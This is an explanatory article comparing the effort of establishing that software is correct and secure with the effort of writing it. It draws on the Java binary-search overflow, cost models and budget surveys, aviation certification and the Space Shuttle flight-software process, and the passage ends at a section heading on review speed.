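# The effort of establishing that software is correct and secure, compared with writing it

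## What counts as establishing that software is correct, and how is the effort measured?

Software is correct when it does what it should on every input it may meet, and secure when no attacker can make it do something else. Writing a program doesn't establish either, so someone has to check it, which requires its own people, tools and budget. Checking takes a fraction of the effort of writing for some programs and many times that effort for others. The comparison has become more important as AI systems write a growing share of new code, because a developer can now obtain code much faster than anyone can read it.

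A defect, or bug, is a fault in a program that can make it behave in unintended ways. A defect that an attacker can exploit is a vulnerability. A program's specification describes what it is intended to do, and may be a set of formulas, a few pages of English or an unwritten understanding within the team. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) use "verification" for everything people do to the software itself to gain assurance, whether they run it, read it or analyze its text. They note that all such work needs some reference to check against.

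Verification in the stricter sense checks a program against its specification, while validation checks that the specification is what users need. NASA's *IV&V Overview* phrases these as "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" If a payroll program's specification contains last year's tax table and the program applies it correctly, the program passes verification but fails validation.

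### A three-line function with a defect

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. At each step it needs the midpoint between two positions:

```
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

The formula is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit Java `int` cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When `low + high` exceeds that limit, the sum overflows to a negative number, and the midpoint is negative too. The search then tries to read an array position that does not exist. A Java program stops with an error, while a C program's behaviour is undefined.

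In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) described finding this defect in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. It had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same line was also in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bentley had proved his version correct and then tested it, but the defect went unnoticed for two decades because it appears only in lists of about a billion elements, which nobody had when he wrote the book.

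### What a clean result shows

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Searching the list 10, 20, 30 for 10, which is there, and for 25, which is not, executes every line and takes every branch of a standard binary search. These two tests reach 100% coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) with the defect still in place. Black and colleagues recommend covering at least 80% of statements, and warn that very high coverage "guarantees little". Passing tests show that the program gave the expected answers on the inputs tested.

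A fuzzer tests software by automatically generating huge numbers of inputs and checking mostly for crashes. Half of all valid pairs of positions make `midpoint` overflow, so a fuzzer that called it directly and checked for negative results would expose the defect within a few tries. A fuzzer that ran the whole search on generated lists would have to build a four-gigabyte list before it could trigger the same defect. The choice of which code to fuzz can therefore matter more than how long the fuzzer runs. When a fuzzer reports no failures, that shows that none of the inputs it tried caused a failure it was checking for.

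Static analysis looks for defects in a program's text without running it. An analyzer might well flag the addition in `midpoint`. It might also produce false positives by flagging hundreds of other additions that can never overflow in practice. People then have to triage the warnings, deciding which defects are real and which matter. No algorithm can detect such defects correctly in every possible program, so any tool will sometimes miss a defect, warn without cause or give up. A clean report means that the tool found none of the patterns it checks for. Black and colleagues list authentication, access control and misuse of cryptography among the things that are hard for analyzers to check.

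In code review, people read a change to a program before the project accepts it. Inspection is an older form of review with fixed roles and a meeting. A careful reader who remembers that computer integers have a limit may see the flaw in `midpoint` at once, though readers of a famous textbook missed it for twenty years. A clean review shows only that the reader saw nothing wrong in the time available. Black and colleagues suggest saving focused manual review for small, risky pieces of code, typically under 100 lines, and giving the reader a specific question, such as whether the code demands authorization where it should.

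A security audit is a paid, time-limited search for vulnerabilities by outside specialists. It often includes penetration testing, in which the specialists simulate attacks on the running system. Auditors might reasonably ignore `midpoint` if no outsider could supply a billion-element list. If they report nothing, it means these auditors found nothing exploitable in the weeks they had.

Certification adds a published standard and an official evaluator. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, a laboratory examines a product and its paperwork at one of seven levels of strictness. The certificate shows that one version of the product met the standard's requirements, not that it has no defects. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, pointed out that the vendor pays the laboratory, whereas under the older American "Orange Book" scheme the party relying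 on the result did the evaluation. NASA wants its independent checkers to be technically, managerially and financially independent, and a laboratory paid by the vendor is not financially independent.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its formal specification. People, and now AI systems, write these proofs in proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, which check every step. For small problems, an automatic prover can complete the whole proof. Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, a worked example for a Haskell programming library, uses an automatic prover to check the midpoint function. The proof fails, and the prover returns a counterexample: with `low` at 2,147,475,456 and `high` at 2,147,483,646, the midpoint is −4,097. The prover completes the proof for every legal pair once the calculation is changed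 to `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is mathematically equivalent but never exceeds the limit.

Bentley's proof of the faulty version treated computer integers as mathematical ones. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, recalls that Bentley called the proof unfinished by some standards and asked how one would rule out errors such as word overflow. A proof is only as sound as its trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted, including the specification, the hardware model and the proof checker. Even *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), whose proof of an operating-system kernel is the best-known example of a laborious proof, assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. Lightweight formal methods model only a design or some of its parts instead of fully proving the code, so a clean result covers only what the model includes.

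Bloch's post offered a corrected line for C, but twenty months later a reader showed that the C standard did not guarantee that line to work either. Bloch had already concluded that no single method, including proof, is enough.

### Why checking can cost more than writing

Finding a defect is a different kind of task from showing that there are none. One pair of numbers is enough to refute `midpoint`, and anyone can confirm the failure by adding them. Meyer makes the same point about a series of faulty binary searches. One failing case refuted each of them, but showing that the working version is correct requires an argument.

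Testing every possible input is rarely feasible. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken over 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, this is too strong for small finite functions, where testing every input amounts to a proof. With 16-bit integers, `midpoint` has about 537 million legal pairs, which would take half a second to test at a billion tests a second. With 32-bit integers, it has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 years at the same rate. Most real programs take far larger inputs than two integers.

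Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If each component is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, Dijkstra puts the chance that a program of *N* components is correct at *p*ᴺ. At 99.9% per component, a program with 1,000 components has a 37% chance of being correct, and one with 10,000 has almost none. He concluded that programmers must structure their code so that someone can demonstrate its correctness. The effort of checking a program therefore depends partly on how its author wrote it, and a reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code may do better to send it back than to keep trying to understand it.

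Statistical testing alone takes too long to establish very high reliability. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is some 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rejected the approach for life-critical systems for this reason. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

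Checking is not always harder than writing. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places tasks on a range. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, understanding someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own, and checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. Once good test cases exist, checking a new solution takes moments. That is true of much everyday programming, but tests catch only the errors they exercise, and `midpoint` passes the obvious tests.

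Establishing that software is secure takes even more effort, because a defender must exclude every vulnerability while an attacker needs only one. Anderson illustrates this with a hypothetical product that has a million defects, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one defect a year. A defender who tests for 10,000,000 hours finds about 10,000, and has a 1% chance of having found the attacker's defect. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, which does not follow from his assumptions and overstates the defender's chances.) If only one defect in a hundred affects security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender spends.

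In the model, all defects are equally hard to find and the two sides search independently. In practice, people using the same tools tend to find the same defects. Black and colleagues give this as one reason to fuzz software before release, because doing so keeps attackers from finding those defects by fuzzing. Anderson also allows for exceptions, such as when a compiler removes a whole class of defects at once or when the security-critical part is small enough to check completely.

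Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the premise, arguing that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it is worth to the attacker. Defenders can raise that cost without finding any defects. Sandboxing forces an attacker to chain several vulnerabilities, and monitoring can expose an attacker who makes a mistake. This seems right as a description of good practice, and it reduces how much checking many systems need. But it changes the claim to "not worth attacking", which depends on who the attackers are and how much they would spend. Gaynor concedes that a defender who guesses wrong about that will be badly surprised.

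### Counting the effort

The checking-to-writing ratio is the effort spent checking a program divided by the effort spent designing and writing it. Effort is usually measured in person-years, person-months, person-weeks or person-days, where a person-year is the work of one person for one year. Program size is measured in lines of code (LOC) or source lines of code (SLOC), which leaves out blank lines and comments.

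Even under this definition, the measured effort depends heavily on how activities are classified. A hypothetical project might spend 4 person-months on design, 6 on coding, 10 on review and testing, 5 on fixing defects (rework), and 10 on building test tools.

| What counts | Checking | Writing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and testing against design and coding | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| The same, without design | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
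| Rework as checking | 15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Rework as writing | 10 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Tools as checking | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Rework and tools as checking, without design | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Rework and tools as writing | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |

The work is the same in every row, but the ratio varies tenfold depending on what is counted. Most of these choices are defensible. Rework, for example, repairs the writers' mistakes but happens because of the checking, so it could be counted as either. Building tools takes real effort on the first project and almost none on the second, so the first may report a ratio of 2.0 and the second 1.0 with no change in method. Klein and colleagues report the tool-building for seL4 separately from the proof, so a reader can work out the ratio with or without it. Other sources give checking as a share of a budget. If the budget covers only writing and checking, a share of 50%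 is a ratio of 1, and a share of 75% is a ratio of 3.

A ratio can also rise because writing software takes less effort than before. If AI cut the invented project's design and coding from 10 person-months to 1 and left review and testing at 10, the ratio would rise from 1 to 10 while the total fell from 20 person-months to 11.

Effort, calendar time and money are different measures. Two auditors who work for three weeks put in six person-weeks. If their firm has an eight-week waiting list, the customer waits eleven weeks for the result, and if they charge three times what a developer costs, the bill equals the cost of eighteen developer-weeks. Black and colleagues describe fuzzing as needing a lot of computing power but little human effort, so it barely affects a ratio of person-months.

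The ratio also doesn't show whether the checking was worthwhile. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that formal verification has stayed rare because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. Kleppmann suggests this is partly because users, not developers, bear the cost of the bugs.

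## How much of a software budget goes on checking?

For about fifty years, textbooks have repeated that testing takes half the cost of a software project, which would make the checking-to-writing ratio about 1. The figure originally came from experience. Surveys and cost models mostly give lower figures, though they often count different work.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

The best-known early answer is a scheduling rule from *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), which recommended giving a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing, split equally between components and the assembled system. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, called this a rule of thumb that had worked for him for some years. He wrote that few of the projects he had examined had planned to spend half their schedule on testing, but most had done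 so. He gave no figures for these projects, and in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a later summary of the book, he conceded that "we lack estimating data".

Brooks's rule applied to the schedule, not the budget. Myers, Sandler and Badgett (2011) recall in *The Art of Software Testing* that when Myers published the first edition in 1979, it was a "well-known rule of thumb" that testing took about 50% of the time and more than 50% of the cost. They write that this still holds a third of a century later, but give no measurements for either date.

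NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) repeats two other frequently cited estimates without any underlying data. In his 1990 textbook, Boris Beizer put testing at half of the labour needed to produce a working program. Beizer also gave a range of 30% to 90%, depending on the accounting methods, which people quote much less often. In a 2002 article, Hailpern and Santhanam wrote that debugging, testing and verification together "can easily range from 50 to 75 percent" of development cost.

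Other rules of thumb give testing a smaller share. *10 Productivity Aphorisms*, a list from a 1987 issue of IEEE Software, gives 60% to design, 15% to development and 25% to testing. Its share for coding is about the same as Brooks's, but its share for testing is half as large. *Don't Assume a 30% Allocation for Testing on Software Budgets* (2016), from the consultancy Cutter, describes an older rule of one third each for design, development and testing. According to Cutter, design and development usually overran, and projects cut testing to compensate. Projects may therefore spend a smaller share on testing than they plan.

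### What surveys found

The NIST study's own estimate is about half the figure it quotes from Beizer. RTI, the research institute that did the study, interviewed people in the industry and estimated that programmers spent 10% of their time debugging and correcting errors, and software engineers 35%. Applied to the US software workforce in 2000, this comes to 302,450 of 1,282,000 full-time jobs, or 24%. The study separately puts formal testing by independent test groups at about 20% of labour costs.

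The study is better known for its estimate that inadequate testing tools and methods cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year. That is the amount developers and users would save if developers found every defect in the same stage of development that introduced it, not the amount the country spent on testing. RTI estimated that feasible improvements would save $22.2 billion. It based both figures on 14 software developers and 277 users in two sectors that made up about 5% of the economy, and called the national totals "approximations only". Users bore $38.3 billion of the $59.5 billion, so developers' budgets include well under half of what defects cost.

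The most widely quoted survey is the yearly *World Quality Report* from Capgemini, a consultancy that sells testing services. In earlier editions, the share of IT budgets spent on quality assurance and testing rose from 18% in 2012 to 35% in 2015, then fell to 23% by 2019. Changes in who answered the survey and what they counted seem a more likely explanation than companies nearly doubling their testing in three years and then cutting it by a third.

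Capgemini's *World Quality Report 2025-26* (2025), a survey of 2,000 executives in 23 countries, has no chapter on budgets. It reports that generative AI has raised testing productivity by 19% on average, although a third of organizations see little effect. Most organizations still consider testing a bottleneck. A 19% productivity gain cuts the effort for the same tests by about 16%. If a project split its effort equally between writing and checking, and only the checking got faster, checking's share would fall from 50% to 46%. If AI also sped up the writing by more than 19%, checking's share would rise.

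Other industry figures are even less precise. IBM, which sells testing tools, says that most firms put 25% or more of their development time into testing. QA Financial's *Testing budgets edge upwards as banks reassess the cost of quality* reports a survey in which 27% of respondents expected no change in their testing budgets and 14% expected cuts, which shows the direction of spending but not its level. In a survey by IDC and Noesis, reported in INKISH's *IDC/Noesis report finds only 8% of EMEA organizations ensure quality at scale*, organizations spent only 37% of development time on new features. This doesn't give the share spent on checking, because the other 63% includes other work and some of the 37% was presumably spent on checking.

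### What reliability costs in the COCOMO II model

COCOMO II is a formula for estimating the effort of a software project before it starts. Its developers fitted it to data from 161 projects, and the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) sets it out:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × (size in thousands of lines)ᴱ × effort multipliers

The exponent E is usually above 1 for large projects, because coordination and integration take up more of the work as a project grows. The multipliers adjust for factors such as the team's skill and the product's complexity. An average project of 100,000 lines has an exponent of 1.15 and multipliers of 1, so it needs 2.94 × 100^1.15 = 586.6 person-months, or about 49 person-years.

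One multiplier depends on how reliable the software has to be, which the model rates by the effect of a failure. Applied to the same project, it gives these results:

| Effect of a failure | Development multiplier | Person-months | Maintenance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 | 481 | 1.23 |
| Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 | 540 | 1.10 |
| Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 | 587 | 1.00 |
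| High financial loss | 1.10 | 645 | 0.99 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 | 739 | 1.07 |

Software whose failure could kill someone thus takes 54% more effort to develop than software whose failure would only be an inconvenience. Part of the effort saved on less reliable software is saved only temporarily, because developers later have to fix the defects they left in. The least reliable version takes 106 fewer person-months to develop than the average one, but 23% more effort to maintain. The extra maintenance cancels out the saving once the average version would have needed about 460 person-months of maintenance.

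The multiplier applies to the whole project, so it doesn't show how much of the extra effort is checking. In the manual's tables, test planning, verification and validation take roughly 19% of the effort on a project of this size, or about 111 person-months. If all of the 152 extra person-months for life-critical software went into those activities, their share would rise to about 36%. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the extra effort would go into more careful design. The model's highest rating is "risk to human life", but organizations can spend far more than it predicts. The Space Shuttle's software is the extreme case.

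### Aviation software

Aviation authorities use a document called DO-178C to judge the software in aircraft. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes a scheme that gives each system a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Security products go through a separate certification, which has its own fees.

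The level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code, and Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* lists the requirements. Levels D and E have no coverage requirement. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program performs some action only if four conditions are all true. One test can be enough for Level C and two for Level B. Level A requires at least five, one with all four conditions true and one for each condition, with only that condition false.

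Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, estimates that the previous version, DO-178B, increased total cost by 20–40%, and says that DO-178C can add more. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives an increase of 25–40% over projects that don't have to comply, partly because of slower development and manual documentation. If a project already spent half its effort on checking, and the whole 25–40% increase went on more checking, the share would rise to 60–64%. If it had spent a quarter, the share would rise to 40–46%.

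The cost rises more from Level D to Level C, where developers first have to write detailed requirements and test against them, than from Level C to Level B. Published productivity ranges for DO-178B are 25 to 64 lines a day at Level D and 15 to 40 at Level C, so a line at Level C takes about 1.6 times the effort. AFuzion, a certification consultancy, says that moving from Level C to Level B adds less than the 50–70% one might expect, because tests written for Level C's detailed requirements already cover 80–90% or more of the branches.

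A 60% increase for one step is hard to reconcile with 20–40% for the whole standard, unless the baselines differ. In AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, the baseline is software such as good financial or consumer products, whose developers already test a lot. A team that tests less would have more to add. These estimates all come from companies with something to sell. Hilderman works for AFuzion, and IBM and Jama Software sell compliance tools.

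### Why the shares disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the testing and debugging that developers do themselves. Suppose a developer spends four hours writing a function, two hours testing it, and two hours tracing and fixing the defect that the tests reveal. Under COCOMO II, unit testing (testing small pieces of code separately) counts as programming, so all eight hours could count as programming. Hailpern and Santhanam include debugging in the cost of assurance, so they would count four of those hours as checking.

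For a program of 128,000 lines, the COCOMO II manual gives 28% of the effort to the integration and test phase, but programming makes up 39% of the work in that phase. That programming is counted as testing when effort is added up by phase, but not when it is added up by activity. Counted by activity, test planning, verification and validation come to 18.5% of the project's effort. The coding and unit testing phase and the integration and test phase together come to 59%, although much of that is writing the software. The USC Center for Software Engineering calls its phase percentages provisional because it had too little data to calibrate them.

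According to Boehm and Basili's rules of thumb (2001), projects spend about 40–50% of their effort on avoidable rework. If testing took another 50%, almost no time would be left to write the software, so the figures for rework and testing must count many of the same hours.

The estimates also use different totals. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, says that finding and fixing bugs takes about $0.50 of every dollar spent on development and maintenance. Maintenance includes a lot of repair work, so this isn't a share of the cost of a new program. The *World Quality Report* uses the whole IT budget, which normally also pays for running existing systems. If development were half of that budget, 23% of the total would be 46% of development.

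Whether testing is measured in calendar time or effort seems to matter less. In the COCOMO II tables, integration and test takes 19–31% of the effort and 20–32% of the schedule, depending on project size. Brooks's rule would still give a share well above that range even if it covered only the testing of components and the assembled system after coding.

### A defensible range

For ordinary commercial software, a reasonable estimate is that testing planned and recorded separately takes 20–30% of development effort, or about 0.25 to 0.4 times the effort spent on everything else. This fits both NIST's figure for independent test groups and the COCOMO II activity tables. If checking also includes developers' own tests, debugging and repairs, its share is roughly 25–60%, or a ratio of 0.3 to 1.5. Half is a plausible rule of thumb for this broader definition, but in NIST's interviews, debugging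 and correcting errors took only a quarter.

Shares above 60% are credible for safety-critical software, although the DO-178C estimates reach that level only if the project was already spending about half its budget on checking. Beizer's 90% reflects accounting choices more than typical spending. Nearly all of these figures come from a time when people wrote code by hand, so they are a baseline for comparison with AI-written software but don't predict how much of its budget will go on checking.

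## What did near-perfect software cost on the Space Shuttle?

The Space Shuttle's flight software shows how much a customer may spend when a defect could kill people. The Shuttle needed active control to fly to orbit and back, and its computers often had to react within a fraction of a second. Four identical computers ran the Primary Avionics Software System. IBM's Houston group wrote it, and the work later passed to Loral and then United Space Alliance. A fifth computer ran a smaller backup program from Rockwell.

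### What NASA paid

The Shuttle's primary software was 30 times as large as the Saturn V moon rocket's, according to *Design, Development, Integration* (Madden and Rone, 1984). NASA had estimated that it would cost $20 million to develop but spent about $200 million, according to *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written under contract to NASA.

Later figures cover maintenance and roughly yearly upgrades. The best come from two National Research Council reviews that NASA requested: *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) and the fuller *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996), a magazine profile, gives figures only for the primary software team.

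| Source | Lines of code | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1992 | 500,000 primary, 90,000 backup | 153 at IBM, 85 at Rockwell, 24 outside verifiers | well over $100 million |
| National Research Council, 1993 | 400,000 primary, 90,000 backup | 24 outside verifiers | well over $100 million, including $60 million for the development contractors and $24 million for a test laboratory |
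| Fishman, 1996 | 420,000 primary | 260 | $35 million |

Fishman's figures work out at $83 a year per line of the primary software. The 1993 figures for the contractors and the laboratory come to $171 a year per line across both programs. The cost per changed line is much higher. The two largest upgrades, in 1990 and 1991, changed 60,000 lines in total, which works out at $2,800 a line on a budget of $84 million a year. From 1983 to 1991 the average was about 17,000 changed lines a year, which would cost about $5,000 each on the same budget. These averages include fixed costs such as running the laboratory, so one extra changed line would have cost less.

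In the two busiest years, the 238 people at IBM and Rockwell changed an average of about 126 lines each per year. The productivity range for Level C aviation software works out to 75 to 200 lines per person in a working week, although that range is for new code and the Shuttle staff also did other work.

The original development also cost far more than a standard model predicts. For 400,000 lines of code whose failure could risk human life, with all other multipliers average, the COCOMO II formula gives about 225 person-years with an exponent of 1.10 and about 300 with 1.15. Fishman's figures work out to about $135,000 per person-year, and even at that 1990s rate, the $200 million development cost would pay for nearly 1,500 person-years. The Shuttle's tiny computer memory, specially designed programming language and changing requirements were not average, and probably explain part of the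 gap.

### How the team worked

NASA wrote the requirements, and a control board decided which changes to make. The specifications ran to 40,000 pages, and according to Fishman about a third of the work came before anyone wrote code. IBM's team explained in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, a 1984 interview, that they worked this way because preventing problems cost less than correcting them.

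Programmers then inspected each design and the code that implemented it. Where modules exchanged data, inspectors checked that both sides used the same names, units, ranges and timing.

A separate verification group tested the software as if nobody had tested it before. The group had almost as many people as the development group and answered to different senior managers. The software then went to NASA's test laboratory, crew simulators and, from 1988, an outside verification contractor.

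If IBM and Rockwell split their $60 million equally between developers and verifiers, adding the cost of the laboratory and the $3.2 million for the outside contractor gives about $57 million for checking and $30 million for writing. The ratio is 1.9, or somewhat more if the developers' own inspections and tests count as checking. This is above the range for ordinary software, but not by enough to explain the cost per line. Writing was also expensive, since $30 million a year for 30,000 changed lines is $1,000 a line before any independent check.

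The team recorded every error, including when it was introduced and why earlier checks had missed it. It then searched the rest of the software for similar errors and changed its reviews to catch them. Orr, who had tested the software before the first flight, describes in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) how this process worked and how it once failed.

In September 1981 the second crew was simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. The third engine had failed about a second after the second, which restarted a routine for switching propellant supplies before its previous run had finished. The routine used a number to select which section of code to run, but it had not reset that number, so it jumped into an unrelated part of the program.

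IBM turned this into a set of questions for every routine that takes more than one pass to finish, such as what happens if it restarts early or if data changes halfway through. The resulting audit should have found another error in the same propellant-switching code, but an analyst apparently explained it away because the requirements were confusing. IBM found that error only in March 1986, after it had flown on 24 missions.

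In 1993 an upgrade took up to 28 months, so the team worked on several at once. By 2001 an upgrade took 36 months, including eight for verification and nine for preparing the software for particular missions, according to United Space Alliance (2001). Computer time was also limited in the early years. One of Orr's tests ran for 18 hours, but he had the test computer for only three hours each weekend, so it took six or seven weeks to finish.

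### The errors that remained

Before the first flight in 1981, the team recorded 2,764 errors in 16 major releases of the primary software, or roughly seven per thousand lines, using the software's 1993 size. IBM's checks later found about 80% of errors before it built a new release and 98% before it first delivered the release, according to its own measures, which the National Research Council reported in 1993.

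Fishman reported that recent versions of the software had one error each, which can only mean errors known at the time. According to Orr, when the Challenger broke up in January 1986, the software contained more than 300 errors that were discovered over the next 25 years. That is less than one error per thousand lines, but hundreds of times the rate that Fishman's figure suggests.

Few of these errors were dangerous. The 1993 assessment counted 16 "severity 1" errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew, in versions released since 1981. Eight were in code that flew, but none took effect in flight. Twelve less severe errors did take effect in flight, and three of those threatened the mission. Orr later counted 17 severity 1 code errors and listed none that flew after flights resumed in 1988.

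This record is partly due to luck as well as checking. The second propellant error mattered only if an engine failed during a particular 1.5-second window. NASA's risk analysts put the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight, assuming the ejection seats also failed to save the crew, and at 1 in 4,400 near the end of the program. Software's share of the total risk of losing the Shuttle and crew stayed at about 2%, because the rest of the vehicle became safer too.

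### The backup program

Rockwell's backup program could take over during ascent and entry if the primary software failed. When the four computers froze in the 1981 simulation, the crew switched to the backup after ten seconds, and it worked. The backup contained 18% of the flight code but occupied 36% of the two companies' staff. If it counts as checking, the ratio of checking to writing is even higher.

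The backup also introduced problems. Two days before the first launch, it could not synchronize with the primary software, so NASA postponed the flight, as Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*. The outside verifiers later found four severity 1 errors in the way the two programs worked together, one of which could have shut down all the main engines.

The backup could not rescue the crew from every failure. If the primary software had already cut off the propellant to the steering jets, switching to the backup would not have restored it. Separately written programs can also share mistakes. In a NASA study of aerospace software errors, Prokop cites an experiment in which several versions written from one specification failed together more often than expected by chance.

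### What outside reviewers thought

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he was scathing about how managers estimated risk but called the software checking "of the highest quality". He wrote that verification tests had found unexpected errors only about six times, and that the team took each one very seriously. He was assessing the checking, not how many errors remained. Over the next two years, an intensive search found five errors that had been in the software during flights and could have killed a crew.

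Feynman also warned against suggestions from managers that NASA cut its elaborate tests now that the software was mature. In 1992 the Shuttle office planned a similar cut, which would have ended the outside verification. This employed 24 people and cost about 3% of the software budget. The National Research Council found that these verifiers had written or prompted 37 error reports since 1988, including 12 of severity 1. At $3.2 million a year, verification cost about $360,000 per report and $1.1 million per severity 1 error. The true figures are probably higher, since the contract originally paid for 40 people. But a replacement Shuttle cost about $2 billion, and NASA decided to keep the verifiers.

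The council's 1993 assessment called the software and the process "in the main, excellent", but found that inspectors mostly checked whether the code matched the design and the design matched the requirements. They focused much less on whether the requirements were right.

In May 1992, the crew of the Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated the approach failed to produce an answer. The requirements specified high-precision numbers for the Shuttle's position and speed, but lower-precision numbers for the limits on the calculation. IBM had coded these requirements correctly, and the software had passed all its tests. The error was in the requirements, so the software had passed verification but failed validation. The ground crew found a workaround just before NASA would have abandoned the rescue.

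The outside verifiers had come close to finding this error. They had built a tool that listed more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed the two kinds of number. To save money, the Shuttle office limited the detailed analysis to functions it considered safety-critical, which did not include the approach routine. The council concluded that a verifier should not depend on the program office for its budget and instructions.

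Inspectors also paid little attention to unusual situations, such as several failures at once. A NASA-sponsored study of two upgrades estimated that handling rare conditions better in design and early testing could have prevented more than half of all failures, and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones. IBM and Rockwell also followed different coding rules and kept some of their procedures secret, and only one NASA employee at the center worked on software safety.

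### Small changes, one customer

The process made even small changes slow, but skipping steps was risky. In 1982 a programmer replaced a fixed limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could set for each mission. NASA supplied the value in feet per second squared, where 0.05 g is 1.61, and nobody converted it. The software used a limit of 1.61 g, 32 times too high. The team had inspected what Orr calls an "ultra simple change" but had not tested it before release. The astronauts discovered the error in training.

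By 2001 the Shuttle software process was so specialized for small changes that United Space Alliance had to work out separately how to test a large new feature.

The method worked even though the requirements were not very stable. Tomayko records more than 2,000 changes to them between 1975 and the first flight, and IBM's team said they were changing constantly. But NASA had control. It was the only customer, it chose the computers, and nobody could add a feature without its approval.

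NASA also trained everyone who used the software, so it could tell them how to avoid a known problem. STS-52, a 1992 mission, flew with 50 waivers for the primary software, each for a known condition accepted as a tolerable risk. Three of the waivers were for errors that could have destroyed the Shuttle, but only in situations that flight procedures or the limits of the design ruled out. A company that sells software to the public can't count on its customers to follow such procedures.

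The method also depended on keeping experienced people. A newcomer needed at least two years to understand the software, and IBM's staff had worked on it for an average of 13 years. Orr reports in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (2010) that morale and turnover were still a problem, especially between 1993 and 1998, when the aerospace industry was consolidating.

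## How many defects do human reviewers find, and how fast?

A careful reviewer finds roughly half of the defects in code, reading about 200 lines an hour. The share varies a lot with the reviewer, the code and the kind of defect. It is much lower for vulnerabilities that nobody has asked the reviewer to look for. Review takes much less time than writing code by hand.

### Fagan's inspections

Inspections like those on the Space Shuttle go back to Michael Fagan of IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described a procedure for about four people: the designer, the programmer, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from another project. Each person first studied the material alone. They then met, and one of them paraphrased the code aloud, covering every branch, while the others looked for errors. The team recorded each error but did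 not discuss how to fix it. The programmer then fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan judged an inspection by the share of existing errors it found. At 50%, a team that finds ten errors should expect ten more to remain. His best result came from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a 4,439-line business program. Design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand lines. Unit tests found another 8 per thousand, while acceptance tests and six months of use found none, so the inspections found 82% of the total. In a case from systems programming, the two inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. A code inspection alone would have found a smaller share.

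These percentages are probably too high, because the total includes only errors that someone noticed. The overflow in Java's binary search went unnoticed for about nine years, so six months of use would not have revealed it.

For systems code, Fagan planned on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. A team of four would therefore spend 32 person-hours preparing and 27 meeting for every thousand lines, a total of 59 before any repairs. An average project in the COCOMO II model takes about 880 person-hours per thousand lines, assuming 150 working hours a month, so the inspection equals about 7% of the project's effort. A single reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need five hours, or 0.6%.

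Fagan argued that inspections saved more than they cost, because an error cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in development as early on. Aetna's project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, compared with the 62 forecast by the company's estimating program. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small project and rests on a comparison with a forecast.

### How fast people can read

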